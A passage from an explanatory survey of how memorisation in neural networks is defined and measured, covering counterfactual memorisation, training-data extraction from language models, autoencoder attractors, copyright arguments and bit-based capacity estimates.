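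A high score does not prove that a network has a separate record of an example either. The threshold rule could place its cut halfway between the largest negative number and the smallest positive one. If the smallest positive number is closer to that negative number than to the next positive one, leaving it out moves the cut past it, and the rule misclassifies it. The number then has a score of 1, even though the rule consists of a single cut. At most two of the 10,000 numbers can have a score of 1 for this reason, so they hardly affect the average.

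The score is also a property of a training procedure, not of a finished network. If a program ignores its training data and always loads the same saved weights, every example has a score of 0, even if those weights originally came from ordinary training on random labels. Someone who has only a network's weights, without the data and the training code, cannot calculate the scores.

The length of training is also part of the procedure. The average score is high if Nanda and colleagues' training stops at epoch 2,000 and close to 0 if it stops at epoch 14,000, which matches the change from stored answers to a general algorithm. At epoch 5,000 the average is still high because test accuracy is still low, although the general algorithm has already begun to form. The score depends only on the network's answers, so it does not reflect internal changes that have not yet affected them.

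### Counterfactual memorisation in text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to text. They replaced the probability of a right label with a model's next-token accuracy on a document, the same measure that Tirumala and colleagues used for exact memorisation. The counterfactual memorisation of document $x$ is

$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(\mathcal{A}(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(\mathcal{A}(S), x)\big],$$

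where $M$ is this accuracy, $S$ is a random subset of the training documents and $\mathcal{A}(S)$ is the model that training on $S$ produces. The first average covers subsets that contain $x$, and the second covers subsets that do not.

They took about two million documents each from news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 language models with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. The models trained on their data 60 times over, far more than large language models usually do.

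| | C4 | RealNews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training text (%) | 44.21 | 47.59 | 66.35 |
| Accuracy on new text (%) | 27.90 | 31.09 | 49.55 |
| Difference (percentage points) | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.8 |

By the same reasoning as for labels, the difference is roughly the average score, so it was about 0.16 or 0.17 in all three collections. None of the models came close to zero error on its training text, but their accuracy still depended noticeably on which documents they had seen.

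The highest-scoring documents were unusual ones, such as text in capital letters, lists, tables and pages in several languages. A news item entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it could predict an additional 65% of its tokens. Reports of particular events tended to have middling to high scores, such as 0.28 for an article about a suspended student. Two almost identical articles about stock options, written from a template, scored only 0.04 each.

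Scores were also low for the hardest documents, because even models trained on them predicted them badly. The score therefore peaked at intermediate difficulty in these language models, whereas in image classifiers with zero training error it rises with the difficulty of the left-out example.

The low scores for templates are another case of the duplicate problem. Suppose a collection contains ten nearly identical documents and each model trains on a random quarter of the collection. A model that did not train on a particular one of them still has a 92% chance of having trained on at least one of the other nine. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that counterfactual memorisation falls as the number of near-duplicates rises, whereas most other measures of memorisation rise with repetition.

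This is an advantage for their purpose, which was to separate private or rare information from common phrases and public knowledge, because text that appears in hundreds of documents is rarely private. But for such text, the score is misleading as a measure of what a model stores. A model might reproduce a famous poem perfectly, and every web page containing the poem would still score close to 0.

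One could instead remove all copies of the poem together and measure how much the model's accuracy on it falls. But this requires deciding which examples to group together. Removing every copy of one poem tests whether the model has stored that poem. Removing all poetry would also lower its accuracy on the poem, but much of that loss would come from the model lacking general knowledge of how poems work. Widening the group therefore makes the result a weaker measure of memorisation.

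### Cheaper estimates and recent theory

Training hundreds of models is impractical for the largest networks, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets, which was 720 times faster. They found only 38 images with a score above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already trained on every image with its label, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer did not remove its influence on the network. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer.

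*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys the other substitutes. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, the estimated effect on the example's own loss is proportional to $g^\top H^{-1} g$. This is large when a small change in the weights can change the example's loss substantially while barely changing the total training loss. The formula comes from simpler models with a single best setting of the weights, and it becomes unreliable in deep networks, where $H$ is also hard to estimate.

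A simpler method tracks how often a network gets an example right or wrong during one training run. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 between this record and a score based on accuracy when the example is left out. For networks that fit all their training data, that accuracy is one minus the leave-one-out score, so the method should usually rank examples well. It can still fail for particular examples, such as the ostriches Baldock and colleagues found, which were easy only for networks that had trained on them.

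Li and colleagues also object that the score does not distinguish between two kinds of example. An unusual but correctly labelled photograph and a mislabelled one can both score 0.9, although a network should learn from the first and ignore the second. They argue that methods which suppress all memorisation, such as private training, therefore discard useful examples along with mislabelled ones. This is a fair criticism of how people use the score, but Feldman's argument implies that the training data alone is sometimes not enough to tell the two kinds apart.

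In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) used a low-compute approximation of the leave-one-out test to compare networks that detect tumours in two kinds of tissue image. They ranked the training images by several measures of difficulty, removed the hardest 5%, retrained, and checked how far accuracy on the removed images fell. The networks for ordinary stained tissue appeared to memorise more than the networks for infrared images, by 4.9 percentage points. Yet the infrared networks had the larger gap between training and test accuracy, 11.2 points against 6.2.

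This does not contradict the identity, because the test images came from patients who were not in the training set. A network that relies on features shared by many images of one patient will do badly on new patients. Leaving out a single image would not reveal this, because other images of the same patient remain in the training set. Oh and colleagues likewise attribute the larger gap to misleading features that many images share. Their method also tests only the hardest images, so it gives no average for the whole dataset.

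Retraining remains the standard way to define the effect for language models, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still gives the definition by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues.

Recent theory has moved from labels to the content of the examples. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, point out that memorising a label does not in general require storing the example itself. They study how much a learner must retain about the examples to decide whether a new point belongs to a particular cluster. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, and each number is only weakly connected to the cluster, so the learner must combine many of them. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, give general inequalities that can strengthen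 results on data memorisation.

Feldman and colleagues prove that when a cluster has only one example, any accurate learner must retain on the order of $d$ bits about that example beyond what it learns about the cluster. With $n$ examples, the minimum falls to the order of $d/n$, and simple methods come close to it as long as $n$ is no larger than about $\sqrt{d}$. For clusters in which a few features always have the same value, the minimum falls much faster, by a factor of about four with each additional example. In a dataset with a long tail, the rarest clusters therefore account for most of what an accurate learner has to store.

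## Memorisation defined by recovering the training data

People who worry about privacy or copyright usually care about input memorisation, so researchers in those fields say a network has memorised a training example if somebody can recover the example from it. Tests of this kind mostly suit networks that produce images or text, because an ordinary image classifier produces only class labels.

### Autoencoders and attractors

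An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. If $f$ is the network's function and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training images, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_i) - x_i \rVert^2.$$

An autoencoder uses each image as its own label. If it has many more weights than it needs, it can bring the training loss practically to zero in different ways. The identity function, $f(x) = x$, fits every image perfectly and contains no information about any of them. Whether an autoencoder with zero training loss has memorised its images therefore depends on which function training finds.

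Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, found that training tends to favour functions that lead back to the training images. The simplest case is a single linear layer whose weights start at zero. As in linear regression, gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest weights, and this fit turns every input into a weighted sum of the training images. With one training image $x$, the trained weights are the matrix $xx^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$. If that image has two pixels with values 3 and 4, the input $(1, 0)$ comes out as $(0.36, 0.48)$, which is $0.12 \times (3, 4)$. Almost any input gives a rescaled version of the training image, so one could recover the image without knowing anything about it.

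When a linear layer is trained on several images, its output is a mixture of them. Deep autoencoders can return individual training images if one applies the network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. A training image is a fixed point if the network returns it unchanged. It is also an attractor if every starting image close enough to it leads to it after enough repetitions.

For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers and the only training example is 2. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 2 + 0.5(x-2)$ both fit it exactly. Applied repeatedly starting from 3, the first function always returns 3. The second gives 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, approaching 2 because its slope is less than 1. Similarly, a training image that the network fits exactly is an attractor if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of the function's slopes at that image) have an absolute value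 below 1. If any eigenvalue has an absolute value above 1, the image is not an attractor.

This condition is demanding, since a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values and the matrix therefore has 12,288 eigenvalues. But Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, found attractors in all the common designs they tried when the training loss was low enough. They trained one autoencoder, with ten layers of 1,024 units, on 500 ImageNet photographs until its loss was at most $10^{-8}$, and all 500 photographs became attractors. Applying the autoencoder repeatedly to damaged copies often restored the originals, though it sometimes led to a different training photograph. They also started from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training photographs.

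Another network learned to turn each of 389 frames of the film *Steamboat Willie* into the next one, and it produced the whole sequence when started from random noise. Noise contains no information about the training set, so the frames must have come from the weights. This is much stronger evidence of input memorisation than zero training loss. However, some of the other autoencoders had attractors that were not training images, so someone without the training set could not be sure that a recovered image came from it.

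The network's design also matters. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a linear convolutional autoencoder with filters three pixels wide needs at least $s-1$ layers to memorise an image of $s$ by $s$ pixels, however many filters each layer has. For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, that is 31 layers. A shallower one can still reproduce the image perfectly, for instance by copying whatever input it receives. (Networks that shrink the image between layers need far fewer.)

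An autoencoder can also have its training images as attractors and reconstruct new images almost perfectly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved this for any training set of $n$ images with $d$ values each. For any $\epsilon > 0$, some two-layer autoencoder with $(n+1)d$ hidden units has all $n$ images as attractors and an expected reconstruction error below $\epsilon$.

A network with a single training example, 0.5, and inputs between 0 and 1 shows how this is possible. The network returns 0.5 for every input within 0.001 of 0.5, returns inputs more than 0.002 away unchanged, and changes steadily in between. Its error is never above 0.001 and is zero for 99.6% of inputs, yet 0.5 is an attractor. The theorem only shows that such networks exist, though the researchers also report trained autoencoders with attractors and very low error. So good performance on new data can't rule out input memorisation.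 Recovery may also depend on the starting point, because applying this network repeatedly to an input more than 0.002 away from 0.5 would never produce 0.5.

### Definitions for language models

For a language model, recovery means getting the model to write out a passage of its training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) introduced $k$-eidetic memorisation. A string is extractable if some prompt leads the model to produce it, and an extractable string is $k$-eidetic memorised if it appears in at most $k$ training examples. Extraction is more worrying when $k$ is small, because a string found on only one web page may be a private phone number, while one found on thousands may just be the correct spelling of a common word. The definition counts examples, not occurrences, so a phone number repeated twenty times on a single page still has $k = 1$ if each page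 is one example.

"Some prompt" is a very loose condition, because the prompt could contain the string along with a request to repeat it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) specifies the prompt. A string is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the model produces it by greedy decoding when prompted with the $k$ tokens that precede it in the training data. Greedy decoding always chooses the highest-scoring next token. Here $k$ is the length of the prompt, not a number of examples. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces the number when prompted with the first four words, the number is extractable with four words of context.

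Researchers often give the model a prefix of 50 tokens and require the next 50 to match the training text. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) note that 50 tokens average about 25 English words, which makes a match by chance very improbable. Longer prefixes recover more passages, so the count of memorised passages depends on the prefix length.

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) scores each passage by the share of tokens in the continuation that the model gets right, but counts the passage as memorised only if the score is 1. If the model gets 49 of 50 tokens right, the passage scores 0.98 and does not count. This threshold is rather strict when the only wrong token is a comma, though it is reasonable when that token is a digit in a phone number.

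These tests need only one trained model, whereas counterfactual memorisation needs hundreds. With enough context, a language model with zero training error would pass the continuation test on its whole training set, including sentences it could have predicted without training on them.

Greedy decoding can miss passages that users would see fairly often, because deployed systems often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore adds a number of attempts $n$ and a probability $p$. A passage is $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent attempts with the same prefix have a probability of at least $p$ of producing the exact continuation at least once. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$. As *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion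 Language Models* (2026) sets out, the number of attempts must then satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

Suppose a model gives the correct first token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6. After a correct start, each of the other 49 tokens has a probability of 0.99. Greedy decoding always takes the wrong first token and never recovers the passage. Sampling from the model's probabilities recovers it with probability $0.4 \times 0.99^{49}$, or about 0.24, per attempt, so nine attempts are enough for a 90% chance of recovery.

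In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied probabilistic extraction to books and found that the amount they could recover varied by model and by book. They argue that both plaintiffs and defendants in copyright lawsuits oversimplify when they make sweeping claims about what language models have memorised.

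### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, allow any prompt but take its length into account. For a model $M$ and a passage $y$, the adversarial compression ratio is

$$\operatorname{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce exactly that passage by greedy decoding. As an illustration, if a quotation has 24 tokens and the shortest such prompt has 6, the ratio is $24/6 = 4$. If the shortest prompt had 30 tokens, the ratio would be 0.8. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training passage as memorised if its ratio is above 1. A prompt that quotes the whole passage doesn't help, because it is at least as long as the passage. In practice, a search may miss the shortest prompt,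 so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

They tested the definition on four kinds of text, using the Pythia language models. They never found a ratio above 1 for any of the 100 strings of random tokens, or for any of the sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights had memorised some sentences from Wikipedia and almost half of a set of famous quotations. Larger models had memorised more of the quotations.

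The random strings are weaker evidence than the news sentences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, and greedy decoding gives only one output per prompt. So at most about one random string in 50,000 could have a ratio above 1, whatever the model had stored. The news sentences are ordinary English, which a good model might conceivably have produced from a short prompt without having seen it.

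The ratio can also reveal passages that a model no longer completes. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this second training, the model completed none of those answers exactly, but a considerable share still had a ratio above 1. When they instructed a chat model not to give famous quotations, it refused to give one, but the ratio for a quotation they tested hardly changed. Failing the continuation test is therefore weak evidence that a passage is gone from the weights.

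### Why average loss is a poor guide to recovery

A low average training loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering a passage. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it after the true preceding text. The probability of producing a whole continuation $s = (t_1, \dots, t_k)$ after a prefix $p$ is a product,

$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

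so a single very improbable token can make exact recovery improbable. The table compares two imaginary continuations of 50 tokens.

| | Continuation A | Continuation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token | 0.999 for 49 tokens, 0.000001 for one | 0.6 for all 50 |
| Average loss | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Exact recovery by greedy decoding | No | Yes |
| Chance of exact recovery in one random attempt | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 120 billion |

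Continuation A has a lower average loss than B, but greedy decoding misses its one improbable token. Greedy decoding reproduces B because each correct token has a probability above one half. Random sampling is more likely to recover A than B, though it is very unlikely to recover either.

The average loss over the whole training set is even less informative. If a model has stored one passage in a million and predicts everything else badly, its average loss is high, but anyone with the opening of that passage can use the model to recover the rest.

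Conversely, a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. The loss is also calculated with the true preceding text as input, and somebody who doesn't know that text may have no prompt that leads to the passage. The autoencoder that learns the identity function is the extreme case, because it has zero training loss but stores no training data that could be recovered.

### Text that a model could predict anyway

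The main objection to extraction tests is that a model may get a passage right simply because it is predictable, an objection Wei and colleagues also made to exact memorisation. A model that can add will complete "100 + 50 =" correctly whether or not the sum was in its training data. Common phrases and stock names cause the same problem, and the compression ratio doesn't avoid it. In *Rethinking LLM memorization*, a summary for a wider audience, Schwarzschild (2024) acknowledges that the prompt "count from 1 to 1000" can produce a very long output and so a very high ratio. He treats such cases as a grey area outside the method's main purpose, which is to test for creative works.

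*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes comparing training passages with similar passages that the model was not trained on. The model cannot have memorised the unseen passages, so the probabilities it assigns them show how well it can predict text of that kind without memorisation. Suppose only 1% of the unseen passages have a probability above some threshold. If we call every training passage above that threshold memorised, we should wrongly flag only about 1% of the passages that the model has not memorised.

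On Wikipedia text, the language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen 10-token continuations about 24% as often as ones from its training data. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length are false positives. The share should be smaller for the usual 50-token test, because longer continuations are much harder to predict from general knowledge. The estimate assumes that the two sets of passages are otherwise equally predictable. If the unseen text covered newer or more unusual subjects, it would be harder to predict, and the training passages would look more memorised than they are.

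In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, three researchers proposed a correction in February 2026 that needs neither unseen text nor retraining. A continuation $s$ counts as memorised only if

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n,$$

where $p$ is its own prefix and $P(s)$ is its average probability after randomly chosen passages from the training data. They used 5,000 such passages in their main experiments. If a phrase has a probability of 0.2 after its own prefix and 0.05 on average after others, the ratio is only 4, which suggests that the phrase is common. If the average is 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000, which suggests a strong link to that particular prefix. They set $n$ separately for each model, using the average ratio for phrases that are known to be easy to predict.

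In the largest Llama and OPT language models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the continuations that passed the first condition failed the second. The figure was highest for four-token names of people, places and organisations. They also tested 1,000 longer passages that each appear only once in the training data, and about 40% of the extractable ones failed the second condition. On this measure, even a passage with $k = 1$ may be extractable because it resembles a lot of other text. In larger models, more continuations met both conditions, but they made up a smaller share of all extractable continuations.

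To validate the ratio, the researchers compared it with counterfactual memorisation for 50 sequences from Wikipedia articles, using small models retrained without each sequence. The correlation was 0.71, but both scores start from $\log P(s \mid p)$ in the same trained model and then subtract a correction, so they would probably correlate somewhat even if the corrections were unrelated.

The method also works better for common phrases than for sums. The answer "150" is unlikely after a random passage but very likely after "100 + 50 =", so it has a high ratio even if the model has only done the addition. Raising $n$ would exclude some of these cases, but also some memorised text.

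Some of the published scores are also hard to believe. "Saginaw Bay" has a ratio of 2.9 in a sentence about one of the bay's tributaries. Taken literally, this means the model is about a third as likely to write "Saginaw Bay" after a random passage as in that sentence, which seems far too high for one bay in Michigan. The results suggest that extraction tests overcount memorisation, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

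### Whether the weights contain a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, wrote their definition for lawyers. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece from the model. They call it regurgitation when a model outputs such a copy, and extraction when a user deliberately prompts it to do so. Memorisation is broader than both because it covers reconstruction by any means, including methods nobody has found yet. A new picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident would not count, even if he were recognisable, because it is not a near-exact copy of any training image.

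One argument that models store training data is that if a model outputs a long passage that was not in the prompt, the information must have come from the weights. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a slightly grainy copy of a training photograph when given only the name of the woman in it.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of reasoning by suggesting that a toothpick contains the *New York Times*, since one could measure its length precisely enough to decode the digits into any article. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that this works for every possible text, so the information comes from the decoding instructions, not the toothpick. A model readily produces some texts and not others, which is evidence of what it has stored. The reply is convincing as long as the prompt contains much less information than the output, which is also the idea behind the compression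 ratio.

They then turn to US copyright law, which defines a copy as an object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". They argue that a model is, under this definition, a copy of whatever it has memorised, but they leave open whether such a copy infringes anyone's rights.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that weights contain information about the training data but deny that successful extraction proves the model holds a copy. They compare a model to an encrypted file whose key nobody has. The file contains as much information as the original, but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can read it. They also point out that researchers can reconstruct images from brain scans using networks trained on natural images, and few people would conclude that the brain contains copies of those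 images. Extraction from language models likewise relies on prior knowledge, such as passages from the book that the researchers want to recover.

The objection about prior knowledge has some merit when the prompt is long and the output is short or predictable. It is much weaker against the autoencoders, which can produce exact training data from random noise. The encrypted file example is a better argument about the legal meaning of "copy" than about storage, since the file does hold the information.

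In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag objects to inferring from some memorised passages that a model is a compressed version of its whole training set. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every recording, but a language model retains some works almost word for word and very little of others, and nobody can reliably predict which. Extracting one book from a model therefore doesn't show that the model contains the rest of its training data.

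*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two court rulings from November 2025 that reached opposite conclusions. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, which had appeared in its outputs. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. The cases concerned different models, works and laws, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict about what neural networks can store. The London ruling also doesn't imply that Stable Diffusion has memorised no images, as the grainy photograph shows.

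The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (January 2026) quoted Lemley as unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only "a set of instructions" for making one on request. Lemley and Cooper later argued that weights store statistical relationships, which can be strong enough for the model to generate a work from its training data. They think US courts, which had not yet decided the question, will most likely take a functional approach under current law and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy.

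A functional test could exclude passages that a model has clearly memorised. Suppose a model produces a 50-token passage from its training data in one attempt in a million, and is billions of times less likely to produce comparable passages it wasn't trained on. Training has evidently left a strong trace of the passage in the weights, and Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition would presumably cover the passage. But a user would need about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it, so a court that required straightforward extraction would probably find no copy. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* would not classify the passage as extractable either, because its definition requires both evidence of memorisation and near-certain recovery within a realistic number of attempts.

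## Memorisation measured in bits

An extraction test classifies each passage as memorised or not, and it can count a passage as memorised even if the model would have predicted it without training on it. Researchers can use information theory to measure memorisation in bits and subtract the part that the model would have predicted anyway.

### Entropy, mutual information and description length

An ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome with probability $p$, so likely outcomes get short codes. A fair coin flip takes 1 bit, and a random label from ten classes takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average code length over all possible outcomes of $X$, which makes it a measure of how uncertain $X$ is. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows $Y$, and the mutual information is the difference:

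$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

If a hint narrows a random label down to two of the ten classes, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so the hint carries 2.32 bits of information about the label.

Entropy describes a random process. The corresponding quantity for a single file is its description length, the size of the shortest message from which a fixed program can rebuild the file. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than a million bits.

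Under all the definitions below, a model has memorised an example to the extent that the example can be described in fewer bits with the model than without it. The definitions differ mainly in how they exclude savings that come from general knowledge.

### Subtracting knowledge of the source

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, used mutual information for this. Let $X$ be the training set, $M$ the trained model and $P$ the source of the data. Their measure is

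$$I(X; M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M, P).$$

An observer who knows everything about the source but has not seen the training set is uncertain about what it contains. The first term measures this uncertainty, and the second measures how much remains after the observer inspects the model. General facts about the source that the model encodes add nothing to the score, because the observer already knew them. The nearest-neighbour rule gets the highest possible score because its model is the training set, even though most of its leave-one-out scores can be zero.

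Brown and colleagues proved that some tasks force a learner to memorise in this sense. In one of them, each example is a list of $d$ zeros and ones from one of many groups. Lists in the same group share the same values at certain positions and are random elsewhere, and the learner has to name the group of a new list. A learner that has seen only one list from a group can't tell the fixed positions from the random ones, so it has to keep most of the list. They proved that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must retain a number of bits proportional to $nd$, the size of the whole training set, and that most of those bits are irrelevant to the task. With much more data, a far smaller model would be just as accurate.

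For labels alone, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, use $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$, the information that the weights $w$ carry about the training labels $\mathbf{y}$ for somebody who already has the inputs $\mathbf{x}$. If there are $k$ classes and the network gets training example $i$ wrong with probability $q_i$, their main theorem implies that

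$$I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) \ge H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) - \sum_i \big(h(q_i) + q_i \log_2(k-1)\big).$$

Here $h(q_i)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $q_i$. If the network makes no training errors, the sum is zero, so $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ must be at least $H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$. Zero training error therefore requires the weights to hold all the information in the labels that the inputs do not determine. For example, if 80% of the MNIST labels are changed to random wrong ones, each label has about 3.26 bits of entropy given its image. Weights with no information about the labels then give a training error of at least 80%, weights with 1 bit per label give at least 40.5%, and a perfect fit needs all 3.26 bits.

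If every image fully determines its label, $H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ is zero and the theorem requires no memorisation. But mutual information can't exceed this entropy, so a lookup table of 50,000 correct labels would also score zero. The measure counts memorised noise, but not stored labels that someone with perfect knowledge of the source could have worked out.

### The reference-model method

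Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted a measure for one finished model and one piece of text, without having to know how the model was trained. They begin with the statistical version. If $\hat\Theta$ is the trained model and $\Theta$ a model of the true source, the total information $I(X; \hat\Theta)$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{unintended memorisation} = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta),$$

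$$\text{generalisation} = I(X; \hat\Theta) - \text{unintended memorisation}.$$

For a single text $x$, a trained model $\hat\theta$ and a reference model $\theta$ that stands for general knowledge of the source, they replace entropy with the shortest description length $H^K$:

$$\operatorname{mem}_U(x) = H^K(x \mid \theta) - H^K(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta).$$

This is the number of bits that the trained model saves somebody who already has the reference model. No program can compute $H^K$ in general, so the method needs a stand-in. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts tokens into a compressor, and the compressed text takes about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives the text. Morris and colleagues therefore use the probabilities directly, without compressing anything. For somebody with both models, they take whichever code is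 shorter. The estimate then simplifies to

$$\operatorname{mem}_U(x) \approx \max\left\{0,\; \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid \hat\theta)}{p(x \mid \theta)}\right\}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a seven-digit phone number a probability of one in ten million, so encoding it takes 23.3 bits. If the trained model gives the number a probability of one half, encoding it takes 1 bit, and the trained model has memorised about 22.3 bits of it. For the answer to "What is $2^{100}$?", a reference model that can do the arithmetic already gives a probability near 1, so almost nothing counts as memorised. Measuring memorisation this way avoids the predictability objection to extraction tests, provided the reference model is good enough.

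Morris and colleagues point out that counterfactual memorisation fits the same scheme if the reference is a model that was not trained on the text.

### Fifty thousand labels in ten classes

The same method applies to the labels of CIFAR-10. Without any model, 50,000 labels from ten classes take $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10$, or about 166,000 bits. A network that gives every training label a probability close to 1 reduces this to almost nothing, whether the labels are true or random. A reference model that gives each true label a probability of 0.95 needs $-\log_2 0.95$, or 0.074 bits, per label. No reference model can do better than guessing on random labels.

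| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bits without a model | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| Bits with the fitted network | About 0 | About 0 |
| Bits with the reference model | 3,700 | 166,000 |
| Generalisation | 162,400 | 0 |
| Unintended memorisation | 3,700 | 166,000 |

Both columns have the same training error and total information, but the amount left to attribute to memorisation differs by a factor of 45.

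The figure of 3,700 bits depends on more than the reference model's accuracy. If the reference model gave 95% of the true labels a probability of 0.99 and the other 5% a probability of 0.01, it would need about 17,300 bits, about 16,600 of them for the 2,500 difficult images. This case is probably more realistic, since real datasets contain unusual and mislabelled photographs.

Zero training error doesn't guarantee that the fitted network's code length is close to zero either, because the right label only has to get the highest probability. A network that gives each true label a probability of 0.6 makes no training errors, but its code length is still 36,800 bits. It would have no unintended memorisation relative to the 0.95 reference, which predicts every label better.

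A lookup table of the true labels would produce the same figures as a network with a good general rule, because the method subtracts what the reference model could have predicted, not what the network worked out by a rule. So the 3,700 bits are best read as the part of the fit that general knowledge can't explain. The network may also have stored many of the other labels.

### How many bits a network can hold

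Purely random data contains nothing general to learn, so any reduction in its code length must come from memorisation. Morris and colleagues used this to measure capacity. They trained small transformers, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights), on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each sequence takes 704 bits. After a million training steps, they subtracted the remaining code length from the dataset's total to get the number of bits memorised.

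Every model with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of the random sequences. If it is trained on more sequences, it holds the same total number of bits, spread over more of them. The highest total for each model is a lower bound on what its weights could store, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use them.

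Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits are evidently not used for storage. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

Other studies got lower figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary sequences. They counted a sequence as memorised only if the model predicted at least 90% of it correctly, and their models saw some sequences far more often than others. The figure of 3.6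 is therefore specific to one kind of model, dataset and training procedure.

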